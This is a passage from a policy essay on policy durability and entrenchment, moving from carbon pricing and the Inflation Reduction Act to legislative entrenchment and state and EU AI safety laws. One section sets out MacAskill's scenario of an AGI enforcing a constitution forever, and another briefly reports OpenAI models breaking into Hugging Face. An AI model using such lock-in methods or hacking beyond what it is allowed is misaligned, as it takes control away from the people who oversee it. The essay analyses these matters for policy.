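British Columbia and the federal government both abolished their carbon charges on consumers but kept separate ones on large industrial emitters. The barrier model would suggest the opposite outcome, since it treats a few well-organised polluters as the main opponents of a carbon price. Logg-Scarvell found that most big Canadian businesses came to accept the industrial charge, and that many argued for keeping it because they wanted stable rules. Harrison's *Carbon Taxation in Six Jurisdictions* likewise found that voters were a greater obstacle than carbon-intensive industries. It compared four countries and two Canadian provinces, and counted carbon taxes in five of the six in 2025. After April of that year, the count could be right only if it included charges on industry.

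The industrial charge may have lasted partly because it was less demanding. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives complains that it exempted a large share of industrial emissions in the name of competitiveness. It is hard to tell how far companies accepted carbon pricing itself rather than just the small amount they had to pay.

Australia's experience was similar. Its national carbon price began in 2012, and a conservative government repealed it after winning the 2013 election. That government then created a weaker rule called the Safeguard Mechanism, which set emissions baselines for large emitters but at first required little of them. Officials who favoured climate action quietly treated it as groundwork for a new carbon market. Nobody bothered to abolish it, and Labor strengthened it into the country's leading climate policy after winning power in 2022. It proved more useful in the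 end than the stronger carbon price, which had become the main issue in an election.

### The Inflation Reduction Act

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was a much larger test of whether a policy's benefits can protect it. It offered up to $730 billion in tax credits and grants for clean energy over ten years and did not set a carbon price. According to CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*, about 85% of the investment and 68% of the jobs were due to go to districts held by Republicans, who had opposed the law. Its supporters hoped that local companies and workers would persuade those Republicans to defend it.

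Some political scientists had encouraged this approach. EconoFact (2021) advised governments to pass policies that could be "entrenched and perhaps even expanded over time". But Galvin and Thurston had already warned in *The Democrats’ Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* that new policies do not automatically create the conditions that protect them.

In January 2025, after Republicans had won the presidency and both houses of Congress, two Oxford researchers tried to predict who would resist a repeal. Mihan and Fankhauser (2025), in *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act*, scored every Republican in the House of Representatives on three measures:

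- how much private clean energy investment companies had announced in the district
- how competitive the seat was
- how often the member had voted for environmental protection

Mihan and Fankhauser named 32 Republicans who might vote against repealing the energy credits, 14 of whom had already signed a letter asking their leaders to keep the credits. The Republican majority was three seats or fewer, so a few defectors could have blocked a repeal bill. Mihan and Fankhauser expected Congress to repeal the credits for electric cars and perhaps leave many others alone, but they warned that party leaders might pressure even the signatories into voting for a wider repeal.

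Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, and President Trump signed it on 4 July 2025. It cut the credits for wind power, solar power and electric cars. The majority was so small that the bill could pass only if nearly all 32 voted for it or stayed away.

The researchers' data suggest that local investment gave the law so little protection because most of the money had gone to districts where a Republican could ignore it and still expect to win the next general election. Of the 25 Republicans whose districts had attracted the most money, 23 held seats that analysts rated as safe, and only four were among the 32. The largest sum, almost $12.8 billion, went to a North Carolina district whose representative had not signed the letter. Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania made the list with no recorded investment in his district, because he had the best environmental voting record in his party.

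### What Congress cut and what it kept

Observers disagree about how much of the law survived. CSIS called the bill essentially a full repeal, especially for wind and solar. Slow Boring's *The investment-led approach to climate only works if you actually do it* said that most of the energy spending was lost but many important provisions remained. One of its readers objected that 40–60% of the subsidies might survive, but cited no source. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Assessing the Energy Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* breaks down the changes by technology, and this breakdown explains much of the disagreement.

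| Technology | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Wind and solar power | Phased out the credits over roughly two years |
| Electric cars | Ended the credits for buyers, worth up to $7,500 a car |
| Battery manufacturing | Set an end date of 2033 for the credit |
| Clean hydrogen | Brought forward the deadline for starting construction by five years, to the end of 2027 |
| New nuclear plants | Kept the credits, with new limits on ties to certain foreign countries |
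| Carbon capture | Kept the credit, and raised it for companies that use the carbon dioxide to extract oil |

"Full repeal" is accurate for electric car buyers, close to accurate for wind and solar, and wrong for nuclear power and carbon capture. But wind and solar provided most new American generating capacity, and the Center on Global Energy Policy says that no other technology could have cut emissions as much in the near term. The law therefore lost a larger share of its effect on emissions than of its credits.

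The amount of investment a tax credit had attracted did not determine whether it survived. Congress ended the credits for electric car buyers even though companies had announced more than $110 billion of investment in electric cars and batteries. Nuclear power, which already had Republican support, and carbon capture, which suited a government that wanted more oil, kept most of their credits. So did newer technologies such as advanced geothermal power, whose credits cost the government relatively little because few projects could claim them.

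The success of wind and solar may have made their tax credits more vulnerable to repeal. As companies built more of both, the credits cost the government more, so ending them would save more. Wind and solar had also become cheap enough to compete without help, so opponents could argue that they no longer needed it.

### Local jobs against party loyalty

In *When Ideology Trumps Economic Interests* (Social Europe, 2025), the economist Dani Rodrik concludes that many Republicans voted against their constituents' economic interests. He writes that some feared retaliation from Trump and others sincerely opposed climate policy. He also considers whether three years was too short for the new industries to become powerful, but dismisses this explanation as an excuse.

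The vote is consistent with both explanations, so it can't settle which is right. Many of the main beneficiaries were safe seats, which supports Rodrik's explanation, since a member who fears the party more than the voters has little reason to protect local jobs. But he also reports that clean energy lobbyists won a delay in phasing out the wind and solar credits, so they had some influence after three years and might have had more after seven.

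An earlier vote shows that local industry can affect how representatives vote. In 2023 the House voted 221 to 201 to overturn President Biden's pause on new solar panel tariffs, with twelve Democrats and eight Republicans breaking with their parties. CSIS found that each solar factory in a district made its representative more than twice as likely to vote for the tariffs, and that this helped explain which Democrats voted to overturn the pause. The number of solar developers in a district made no detectable difference, although the tariffs would have raised the price they paid for imported panels.

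Rebelling was easier in the tariff vote because the solar industry was divided, Republicans could present a vote for tariffs as a vote against China, and nothing else depended on the result. In 2025, a Republican who wanted to save the wind and solar credits would have had to hold up the president's entire budget. A policy may be safer if its opponents have to attack it in a separate vote.

The tariff vote also shows a risk in creating supporters for a policy. The manufacturers used their influence to make imported panels more expensive, which would have slowed the spread of solar power. Like the German renewables lobby, they were defending their own income, which did not always depend on cutting emissions.

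### The health law that survived

The Affordable Care Act, the American health reform of 2010, let young adults stay on their parents' insurance. Levin and colleagues also expected this clause to be hard to reverse, because it had won supporters.

Republicans tried to repeal the health law in 2017, when they controlled Congress and the presidency. The House passed a bill in May, but the Senate rejected the final attempt in July by 51 votes to 49, with three Republicans voting against it. The clause survived, though the main Republican bills would have kept it anyway.

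This supports Levin and colleagues' claim about the clause, but it does not show that the clause protected the rest of the law. Republicans could promise to keep the popular part while abolishing much of the rest. The clause also does not seem to have made young people more politically active. It did not raise their voter turnout, perhaps because the insurance came from a parent's private plan and the government's role was hard to see.

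Other benefits were harder to separate from the law. It had paid states to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and repeal threatened that coverage. Public approval of the law was higher in states that had accepted the extension, but only after the 2016 election made repeal a real possibility. A policy's supporters may therefore stay quiet until they are about to lose something, and earlier surveys may underestimate their support.

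In December 2017 Congress cut the Affordable Care Act's unpopular tax penalty for people without insurance to zero, but left most of the law's benefits in place. British Columbia later abolished its carbon tax and kept the income tax cuts. In both cases, politicians removed a burden but kept the benefits that had helped to justify it.

### How a policy can create its own opponents

Policy feedback is the effect of a policy on later politics. Researchers long concentrated on policies that strengthen their own support, as the four processes of path dependence do. In 2015 Alan Jacobs, who had studied pension reform, and Kent Weaver described the opposite, self-undermining feedback, in which a policy's own effects increase the pressure to replace it. They proposed three ways in which this can happen:

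1. Organised groups suffer losses that they did not expect. European support for biofuels began with a coalition of farmers, manufacturers and environmentalists, but some of them turned against it once they understood its effects on land use and food prices. The EU then reduced its support.
2. Politicians draw attention to what a policy costs voters, who tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. Canadian politicians did this at petrol stations, where the tax was easy to see and the rebates were not.
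3. People become aware of more alternatives, so critics can offer a replacement instead of merely objecting. Eby, for example, could promise to keep charging large polluters and to subsidise heat pumps.

*When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, a study of the health law, argues that scholars had mostly studied the political effects of a policy's benefits, but that burdens such as taxes should have effects too. Canada's federal government tried to counter the burden of its carbon charge by making the benefit more visible. It returned the money to households in quarterly payments, and most households received more than they paid. It kept changing how it made the payments so that people would notice them, much as Levin and colleagues had advised British Columbia to publicise its tax cuts. Logg-Scarvell thinks these efforts helped the charge last longer than Australia's, but they were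 not enough to save it.

A repealed policy was self-undermining only if it helped create the opposition to it, and outside events often matter as well. The inflation of 2022 and 2023 made people much less willing to pay a carbon tax, though such a tax was not its main cause. Slow Boring points out that the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits provoked little public anger. They were vulnerable mainly because their opponents won an election before the credits had gained enough committed defenders.

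This difference affects whether a policy becomes harder to repeal as it ages. The clean energy credits might have become harder to cut if companies had finished more factories and hired more workers. British Columbia's tax had far longer to gain public support, but its rising price made it easier to attack. Protesters across Canada blocked highways over the annual increases in 2023 and 2024, and the next increase was due on the day the tax ended.

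## The costs of binding later decision-makers, and ways to limit them

Stronger legal protection might have saved British Columbia's carbon tax, but the same protection would also keep a bad tax in place. Later voters may also resent a decision that earlier voters made for them, and people with worse aims can use the same legal protections.

Lazarus hoped to limit these dangers by making a law harder to weaken than to strengthen. He called this "asymmetric precommitment" and explained it in *Super Wicked Problems and Climate Change*, which he wrote when he expected Congress to pass a climate law soon.

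### How Lazarus's one-way rules would work

Companies that had to cut their emissions would keep pressing lawmakers to relax the law, Lazarus argued, while many of the people it protected had not been born. A procedure that treated both sides alike would therefore favour the companies over time. He suggested several ways to make up for this:

- Congress could relax a limit only after an expert body had reported how the change would affect the law's goals.
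- Courts would presume that an amendment relaxing the law expired after a set number of years, unless Congress had said otherwise.
- If the regulator missed a deadline, a strict default rule would take effect, so companies would gain nothing by delaying it.
- Congress would decide in advance how strict the limits should be at each level of danger, and a politically independent body would decide which level applied.
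- Federal law would stop overriding the states' own climate laws if the federal programme fell short.

Lazarus wanted weakening the law to be "hard (but never impossible)". A later Congress could abolish even the reporting requirement by an ordinary majority, though it would have to do so openly.

Congress never passed the climate law, so nobody has tried Lazarus's full set of devices. In *The Super Wicked Problem of Donald Trump* (2020), he admitted that he had been too optimistic and had overlooked how hard agency regulations can be to reverse. The Clean Air Act offers some older evidence, because it contained several of the devices. According to *Comment on Super Wicked Problems and Climate Change*, Congress had substantially amended the Act only twice since 1970. But Lazarus points out that American procedure makes any major law difficult to change, so his devices may explain little of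 the Act's stability.

### Rules made before anyone knows enough

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a dilemma now named after him. While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Callander's race between regulators and industry is a political version of this dilemma, in which the industry's power makes late control difficult.

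Acting early avoids the expense of later changes, but lawmakers still have to act without knowing what the effects will be. It can also recreate the dilemma, because people adapt to rules much as they adapt to machines. Suppose that ten years after the rule on human review of rejected insurance claims becomes law, an independent appeal turns out to protect claimants better. By then the reviewers would have jobs to defend, and the legal barriers meant to stop insurers from weakening the law would also make it harder to improve.

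Lawmakers have sometimes declined to bind themselves for this reason. The political theorist Jon Elster gives two examples in *Ulises revisitado*, an essay on constitutions. One delegate to the 1787 US Constitutional Convention detested paper money but did not want to ban it. He could not foresee every emergency, and he thought a ban might have made the last war impossible to fight. In 1946 Italy's parliament decided against writing a stable currency into the constitution, partly because the government might need a free hand in wartime.

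The value of a lock-in device depends heavily on whether it protects good rules better than bad ones. Suppose a good rule is worth 10 if it survives, a bad one is worth −10, and a repealed one is worth nothing. Suppose also that 50% of good rules and 20% of bad ones survive as ordinary laws, and that locking rules in raises the survival rate to 90% for both kinds. If laws are instead fairly hard to repeal but officials must review them regularly, 80% of good rules and 40% of bad ones survive.

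| Chance that the rule is good | Ordinary law | Locked-in rule | Protected law with reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 4.3 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

Locking the rule in is the best choice only when the government is very confident in it, and 90% confidence in an AI rule written today would be hard to justify. The value of the third option depends on how good the reviews are. If 80% of bad rules also survived review, the option's value in the middle row would fall from 4.4 to 3.2, below that of the locked-in rule.

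In response to such worries, Lazarus argued that waiting also binds people. Those who inherit a ruined climate have fewer choices than those who inherit a strict law they can repeal. The same is true of AI if delay could leave people unable to act later. This is a good argument for making rules early, but it gives no reason to make them permanent.

His one-way devices also require lawmakers to know which direction is safe. For the climate this is fairly clear, because lower emissions mean less warming. It is less clear for human influence, which has no comparable measure. A ban on publishing model weights, for example, might prevent some misuse while giving a few developers more control over everyone else. If the ban were easy to tighten and hard to relax, lawmakers could keep moving in the wrong direction.

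### Ulysses and his crew

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Elster once used this story to explain independent central banks and regular elections as ways for a society to protect itself from its own bad impulses. He had changed his mind by *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). In its preface, he credits his mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, with the remark that political actors want "only to bind others" and never themselves. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and he notes that Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

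The French constitution of 1791 is one of Elster's examples. In July 1789, King Louis XVI gathered troops around Versailles while the assembly was meeting there. The assembly later barred him from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The king had no part in making this rule, so it was not a case of self-binding.

A majority can also bind its successors. Suppose 51% of a constitution's drafters favour a policy but expect to be outnumbered soon. They can adopt the policy and require 67% for any change, so a later majority of 66% could not repeal it.

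Elster counts Hungary's creation of a powerful constitutional court in 1989–90 as self-binding, because the members of parliament who approved it gave the court power over parliament's own laws. But a society has almost no outside party to enforce its commitments. A person can put money in an account that the bank will not open for a year, whereas a country can usually change any institution it relies on to restrain it. The few exceptions include international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund.

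### May one legislature bind the next?

Under American constitutional law, a legislature may not bind its successors. In 1879 the Supreme Court refused to enforce an Ohio law that had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat. Lawyers call such attempts legislative entrenchment, which is different from the growth in support that Levin and colleagues describe.

Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argued that courts should drop the rule that a legislature may not bind its successors. They imagine a law that bans bicycles from a park and adds that only a two-thirds majority may lift the ban. The two-thirds requirement must also apply to its own repeal, or a later simple majority could repeal the requirement and then the ban. Such laws can be useful. For instance, a lender may charge a government less interest if a later government would need a supermajority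 to default.

Posner and Vermeule mainly argue that legislatures bind their successors all the time. For example, a legislature that wants to keep bicycles out of a park could replace the smooth paths with gravel instead of passing a ban. A later majority that wanted cyclists back would have to pay for new paving. Posner and Vermeule see no good reason to allow a physical obstacle but forbid a legal one. They also point out that nobody objects to sunset clauses, which affect later legislatures too by ending a law on a set date.

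The gravel example shows that no government can leave its successors entirely free. But the first legislature has to pay for the gravel, and any later majority that cares enough can pay to remove it. A two-thirds rule costs almost nothing to enact, and a later majority of 60% cannot override it, however much it is willing to spend. Sunset clauses are less restrictive than they look, because an ordinary majority can pass an expired law again.

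In *Symmetric Entrenchment*, Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) defended the traditional rule and proposed a compromise on when such protection is desirable. Lawmakers should generally need the same supermajority to pass a protected measure as to repeal it. The higher threshold would tend to produce better measures, offsetting the added danger of protecting them. It would also prevent the case Elster described, in which 51% impose a 67% rule on everyone else.

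The compromise is fair but would be slow. If 55% of lawmakers supported a right to human review of AI decisions, they could pass it only as an ordinary law. To entrench it, they would have to wait for a larger majority, which they might never get if adoption of AI was strengthening their opponents. They would do better to pass the ordinary law and try to build support for it, as Levin and colleagues recommend.

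### When the wrong people get there first

Each of these devices works for anyone with enough power to adopt it. A party can protect itself, rather than any particular law, by redrawing electoral districts or restricting who may vote. Levinson and Sachs (2015) discuss both as forms of entrenchment, alongside the transfer of decisions from legislatures to courts and agencies.

Protecting an independent agency from political control can help or harm the public. Lazarus recommended long, staggered terms for climate regulators so that no single president could replace them all. Suppose an AI regulator has five members who serve ten years each, with one term ending every two years. A new government would need between four and six years to appoint a majority. This delay would protect the public if the industry wanted the government to weaken the regulator. But if the industry had influenced the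 first appointments, it would benefit from the delay, even if voters had elected the new government to remove that influence.

Lazarus also wanted to fund regulation by selling emission permits, so that hostile congressional committees could not cut the budget. The equivalent for AI might be a fee on companies' revenue. This would give the regulator a steady income, but also a reason to want the industry to grow.

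He knew that lawmakers sometimes give official roles to already powerful interests. American fisheries law, for example, gives regional councils much of the responsibility for setting policy, and he thought this had increased the influence of large commercial fishing companies. He wanted to give such roles to people who would speak for future generations, but he conceded that no design could rule out a takeover by other interests.

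Elster describes two ways to keep a protected institution answerable. A constitution can let a supermajority of the legislature dismiss the central bank's board. Norway instead let the government instruct its central bank, but required the government to inform parliament when it did. The Norwegian method would suit an AI regulator better where the danger is quiet lobbying, because ministers could still correct the regulator but would have to defend their decision in public.

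Elster also considers delaying the effect of constitutional rules by, say, ten years, so that the people writing them cannot tell whom the rules will favour. He calls the idea utopian because countries tend to write constitutions in a crisis, when they cannot wait. Such a delay looks no more practical for AI.

One could reply that refusing to use these devices will not stop others from using them. That is a reason to protect some things, though every faction tells itself the same. The argument is strongest for rules that would still be acceptable if one's opponents were in charge of them.

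### If AI could enforce a rule forever

Until now, people have been able to escape even the strictest laws. Rulers die, their heirs disagree with them, soldiers change sides, and judges find new meanings in old texts. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove most of these escape routes. He builds on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, and describes how a dominant government could make a constitution last indefinitely:

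1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It puts this AGI in charge of the country, or builds police and military systems that obey the constitution and block any attempt to replace them.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. As newer systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still follow the constitution.

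MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court. In Elster's terms, the AGI would be the outsider who holds the rope, but unlike the sailors, it would never tire or wonder whether to let go.

Other sources of change might fade too. Leaders could live indefinitely, or design their successors to share their values. If one country became dominant, it would have no rivals to overthrow it. MacAskill also thinks that a group could start with much weaker control and build on it. A government sure of staying in power for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and with it the point of no return would come well before anyone had a machine that could enforce a law forever.

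MacAskill expects the range of possible futures, measured by how good or bad they would be, to narrow by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. These figures are his own judgement, and nobody could test them now. The method also depends on developers learning to give an AGI a precise goal and keep that goal from drifting. Even then, cases would arise that a constitution's drafters never imagined, and the original copy could answer questions about them consistently but wrongly.

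His argument is stronger as a warning than as a forecast, because many rulers have tried to make their power last and only one would need to succeed. It also matters for early rules, because permanence would make a good one more valuable and a bad one more harmful. But people who remain free to choose can readopt a good rule they dropped by mistake, whereas nobody could remove a permanent bad one.

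MacAskill thinks two countries might both gain from a treaty enforced by AI, since it could prevent a war or an economic conflict between them, and he notes that such a treaty need not last indefinitely. An explicitly temporary commitment would limit the damage from a mistake, provided it really ended. For example, a treaty that gave one government control of the enforcement system for ten years could leave that government strong enough to ignore the end date.

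### What each device binds, and who can undo it

| Device | What it binds | Who can undo it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unamendable clause | Every later legislature | Nobody, short of a new constitution or a revolution | A mistake has no legal remedy |
| Supermajority rule | Ordinary majorities | A large majority | A minority can block a correction |
| Independent agency | Ministers' day-to-day control | The legislature, unless the constitution protects the agency | Industry influence, or excessive rigidity |
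| One-way law | Attempts to weaken it | An ordinary majority, after extra steps | The protected direction turns out to be wrong |
| Review clause | Lawmakers' time and attention | An ordinary majority | The review becomes a formality |
| Sunset clause | Supporters, who must renew the law | An ordinary majority, which can renew it or let it end | Opponents win by doing nothing |
| Temporary commitment | The parties, for a fixed period | The parties, once the period ends | Someone uses the period to gain lasting control |

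The legal strength of a commitment device can be a poor guide to its effect. Elster reports that India's parliament regularly amended the constitution after the courts had struck down its laws, and that Austria's did much the same. Poland's constitution of 1791 provided for a special assembly to revise it every 25 years, but it was in force for only two years. California's carbon market, by contrast, was approaching its end date but survived because enough lawmakers wanted to renew it.

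A required delay can also protect a rule without demanding a huge majority. Sweden's constitution changes only if two successive parliaments agree, and Norway's requires one parliament to propose an amendment and a later one to adopt it, so voters get an election between the proposal and the decision. A similar delay in AI policy would protect people from a hasty surrender of their rights, but it would also delay corrections by years, during which AI might change a lot.

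Sunset and review clauses both help lawmakers correct mistakes, but a sunset clause favours a law's opponents because the law ends if lawmakers cannot agree to renew it. It suits a power that people would want to expire by default, such as a government's emergency authority to take over data centres. A review clause is safer for a right to human review, because the right stays in force while lawmakers debate it.

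### Locking in only the ability to revise

One possible compromise is to leave every policy open to repeal and protect only people's ability to change course. Lawmakers could then correct a mistaken rule about AI, but no majority could cancel elections or hand the army to a system that later governments could not control.

This looks contradictory at first, because a protection that a later majority can remove locks in nothing, and one that no majority can remove closes at least one rule to revision. Constitutions already have this problem. Germany's constitution protects the country's federal structure from amendment, but Elster notes that the clause protecting it does not list itself as protected. Posner and Vermeule's solution for the bicycle ban would close this gap by making the rule cover itself too.

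The contradiction is only apparent, because a rule about how to make decisions differs from the decisions made under it. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* criticises the Ulysses story on similar grounds. Ulysses could form a plan by himself, but a people needs a rule for making collective choices before it can choose anything. A majority that protects elections limits its successors in one respect but gives them the means to decide everything else, which they would lose if it abolished elections.

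The Romanian and Hungarian constitutions that Elster studied allowed lawmakers to change rights only by extending them. Hungary's rule lasted only until the two-thirds majority elected in 2010 replaced the whole constitution, so a legal guarantee of revision still needs people willing and able to defend it.

Preserving future choice also takes more than law. A ministry may keep the legal right to stop using an AI system after the staff who could do the work without it have left and the old records have become unreadable. Preserving the choice in practice would mean paying for trained people and usable alternatives every year, and lawmakers would argue about how much was necessary. Almost any restriction on AI could be defended as essential to future choice. A short list of requirements with practical tests, such as whether the ministry could run for a month without the system, would be harder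 to abuse.

This compromise gives up much of the durability that Levin and colleagues wanted. It would not have saved British Columbia's carbon tax, and it would not prevent voters from repealing a right to human review at the next election. Particular policies would still need to win supporters. The compromise also would not protect people from every lawful government, because if one elected government can redirect a military AI, so can the next.

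The compromise is coherent as a minimum, and it would work best against a sudden seizure of power, when people could see that someone was trying to take away their choice. It would work less well against gradual disempowerment, because voters could approve each new transfer of work to AI, knowing that they could legally reverse it, until reversing all the transfers together had become too difficult. Protecting only elections and formal powers would not prevent this, so the law would also have to protect the practical ability to take work back from AI.

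## AI laws judged as ratchets

Most AI laws aim to stop the most powerful models from causing a disaster, not to protect people's practical ability to take work back from AI. They could still help preserve human influence if lawmakers can build on them, which depends partly on whether the laws are proving easier to tighten than to loosen.

### The four barriers in AI policy

Each barrier that Pahle and colleagues found in climate policy has a counterpart in AI policy:

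- Cost: a large developer can write a safety framework cheaply, but it may lose a great deal of revenue if it has to delay or withhold a model.
- Distribution of gains and losses: a few rich developers would pay, while the people whom a rule protects are scattered and may never know that it helped them.
- Institutions: regulators are short of staff, computing power and information.
- Fear of falling behind: a government that restrains its own companies may lose business, or a military advantage, to one that does not.

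AI rules tend to attract organised opponents before they attract supporters. Leicht (2024) explains in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that a rule against a future danger immediately burdens companies with paperwork, while nobody's life visibly improves. Climate policy could begin with subsidies, which paid solar firms long before anyone benefited from lower emissions. AI safety laws have mostly begun with requirements, so they have had fewer defenders.

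The fear of falling behind also works differently in AI than in climate policy. Germany's spending on solar power made panels cheaper for every country, and AI developers can likewise freely adopt a safety technique that a rival publishes. But no technique removes the advantage of releasing a powerful model first.

As with a carbon price, the lowest barrier limits how strict a policy can be. Suppose companies would tolerate outside audits but not licences, while the regulator has only enough staff to read what companies publish. Hiring staff would then allow a stricter policy than another campaign against the companies would. New York was close to this position in 2026. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September, less than four months before the law it oversees was due to take effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul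 announces*).

### From disclosure to limits

Many supporters of light AI laws see them as a first step. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a belief that disclosure can provide the information future AI policy will need. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. These arguments imply a sequence from disclosure to incident reporting, then to outside audits and finally to licences or limits.

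| Step | Barrier it could lower | How it could work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Institutions | Regulators learn what developers test for and what they promise | Companies publish vague promises |
| Incident reporting | Institutions, and distribution of gains and losses | Officials see which dangers recur, and the public learns who gets hurt | The reports stay secret |
| Outside audit | Institutions and cost | Auditors supply expertise that the state lacks, and checks get cheaper with practice | Auditors check documents instead of models |
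| Licence or limit | Fear of falling behind | All companies in a market face the same restraint, so none loses by complying alone | Companies abroad carry on |

New York's reporting rule will give the state more information about AI incidents but is unlikely to win the law many supporters. From January 2027, developers must report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Secrecy may make companies more candid and keep useful details from attackers, but it also means that the public may learn little from the reports.

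The larger weakness is that disclosure, reporting and audits do little to reduce the fear of falling behind, which is the barrier most likely to block a licensing requirement. The White House came close to such a requirement in 2026. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find software vulnerabilities on its own, officials considered making developers prove that such models were safe before release. The order that followed in June made government review voluntary, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

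Governments can also skip the earlier steps. That same month, CSIS notes, the federal government issued an export control directive blocking people who were not US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models. Rivalry with other countries was a reason for this limit, though it controlled who could use the models and did not restrain their development.

### From SB 1047 to a template for three states

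California's legislature first tried to start near the strict end with SB 1047, which would have put duties on developers, the companies that rent them computing power, and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that its rules depended on models' size and too little on whether people used them in risky settings. Leicht warned three months later that opponents had emerged from the fight knowing each other and knowing which arguments worked.

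Lawmakers then dropped much of what companies had fought. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a general shift in state bills from liability towards transparency. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who report dangers. The legislature added a requirement for outside audits in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to industry lobbying. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also lost an audit requirement and its protections for whistleblowers before it became law in December 2025.

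The audit requirement returned within a year, when Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that reuses California's definitions and adds annual audits from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) sets out the details. A large developer must hire an independent auditor with expertise in model safety and publish a redacted version of the report, which must explain every failure to comply. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state can also charge developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law, which protects the regulator from budget cuts, as Lazarus wanted for climate policy.

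OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. Only five senators opposed it and the House passed it unanimously, according to Dougherty (2026) in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. California followed in September with two laws on AI auditors. Newsom also ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations, Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. American states moved from disclosure to audits in ten months, at least on paper, whereas large emitters took years to move from their earlier climate policies to a carbon price.

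It is less clear that the first law made the later ones possible. Illinois could copy a tested text, which saved its lawmakers work and spared companies a new set of definitions. But 2026 also brought frightening incidents, which could have led to stricter laws without SB 53. The House sponsor of the Illinois bill cited Mythos when he argued for the bill. California's law did not cover the best-known incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that narrowing the law had been a mistake. California still sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

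These laws could also weaken without anyone voting to change them. They cover only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. CSIS reports that Epoch AI, which estimates the size of leading models, counted three above that threshold in May 2026, all from OpenAI or xAI. If developers learn to build more capable models with less computing power, the most dangerous ones could fall outside the laws. The EU sets its threshold ten times lower and can also designate models below it, so its rules are less exposed to this problem.

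### The EU AI Act's moving deadlines

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and organisations that use them must assign competent staff to do so. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

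In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date, and from Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

| Duty | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| First set of bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
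| Bans on AI-made intimate deepfakes and child abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was weak institutions. Companies that follow official European standards are presumed to comply with the Act, but the bodies writing those standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026, so most companies would have had to meet the high-risk rules without the easiest way to prove compliance.

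Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, complains that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" because they moved deadlines and left most of the substance alone. Her complaint is evidence that the Act is hard to repeal. But opponents may not need to repeal a rule if they can keep postponing it. The Act also exempts many high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their makers change them significantly, so a later start exempts more systems. Governments have similarly exempted old power plants from new pollution standards.

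The EU postponed the duties that had not yet begun and kept the ones already in force. The high-risk rules had not yet helped anyone get a job or a loan, so few people knew they had something to lose. The law that delayed these rules also added bans on practices with obvious victims.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In the United States, the main threat to state AI laws is pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state ones. Republicans in Congress tried to include a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it in July 2025. Senators could reject the moratorium in a separate vote, an option that House defenders of the bill's clean energy tax credits did not have.

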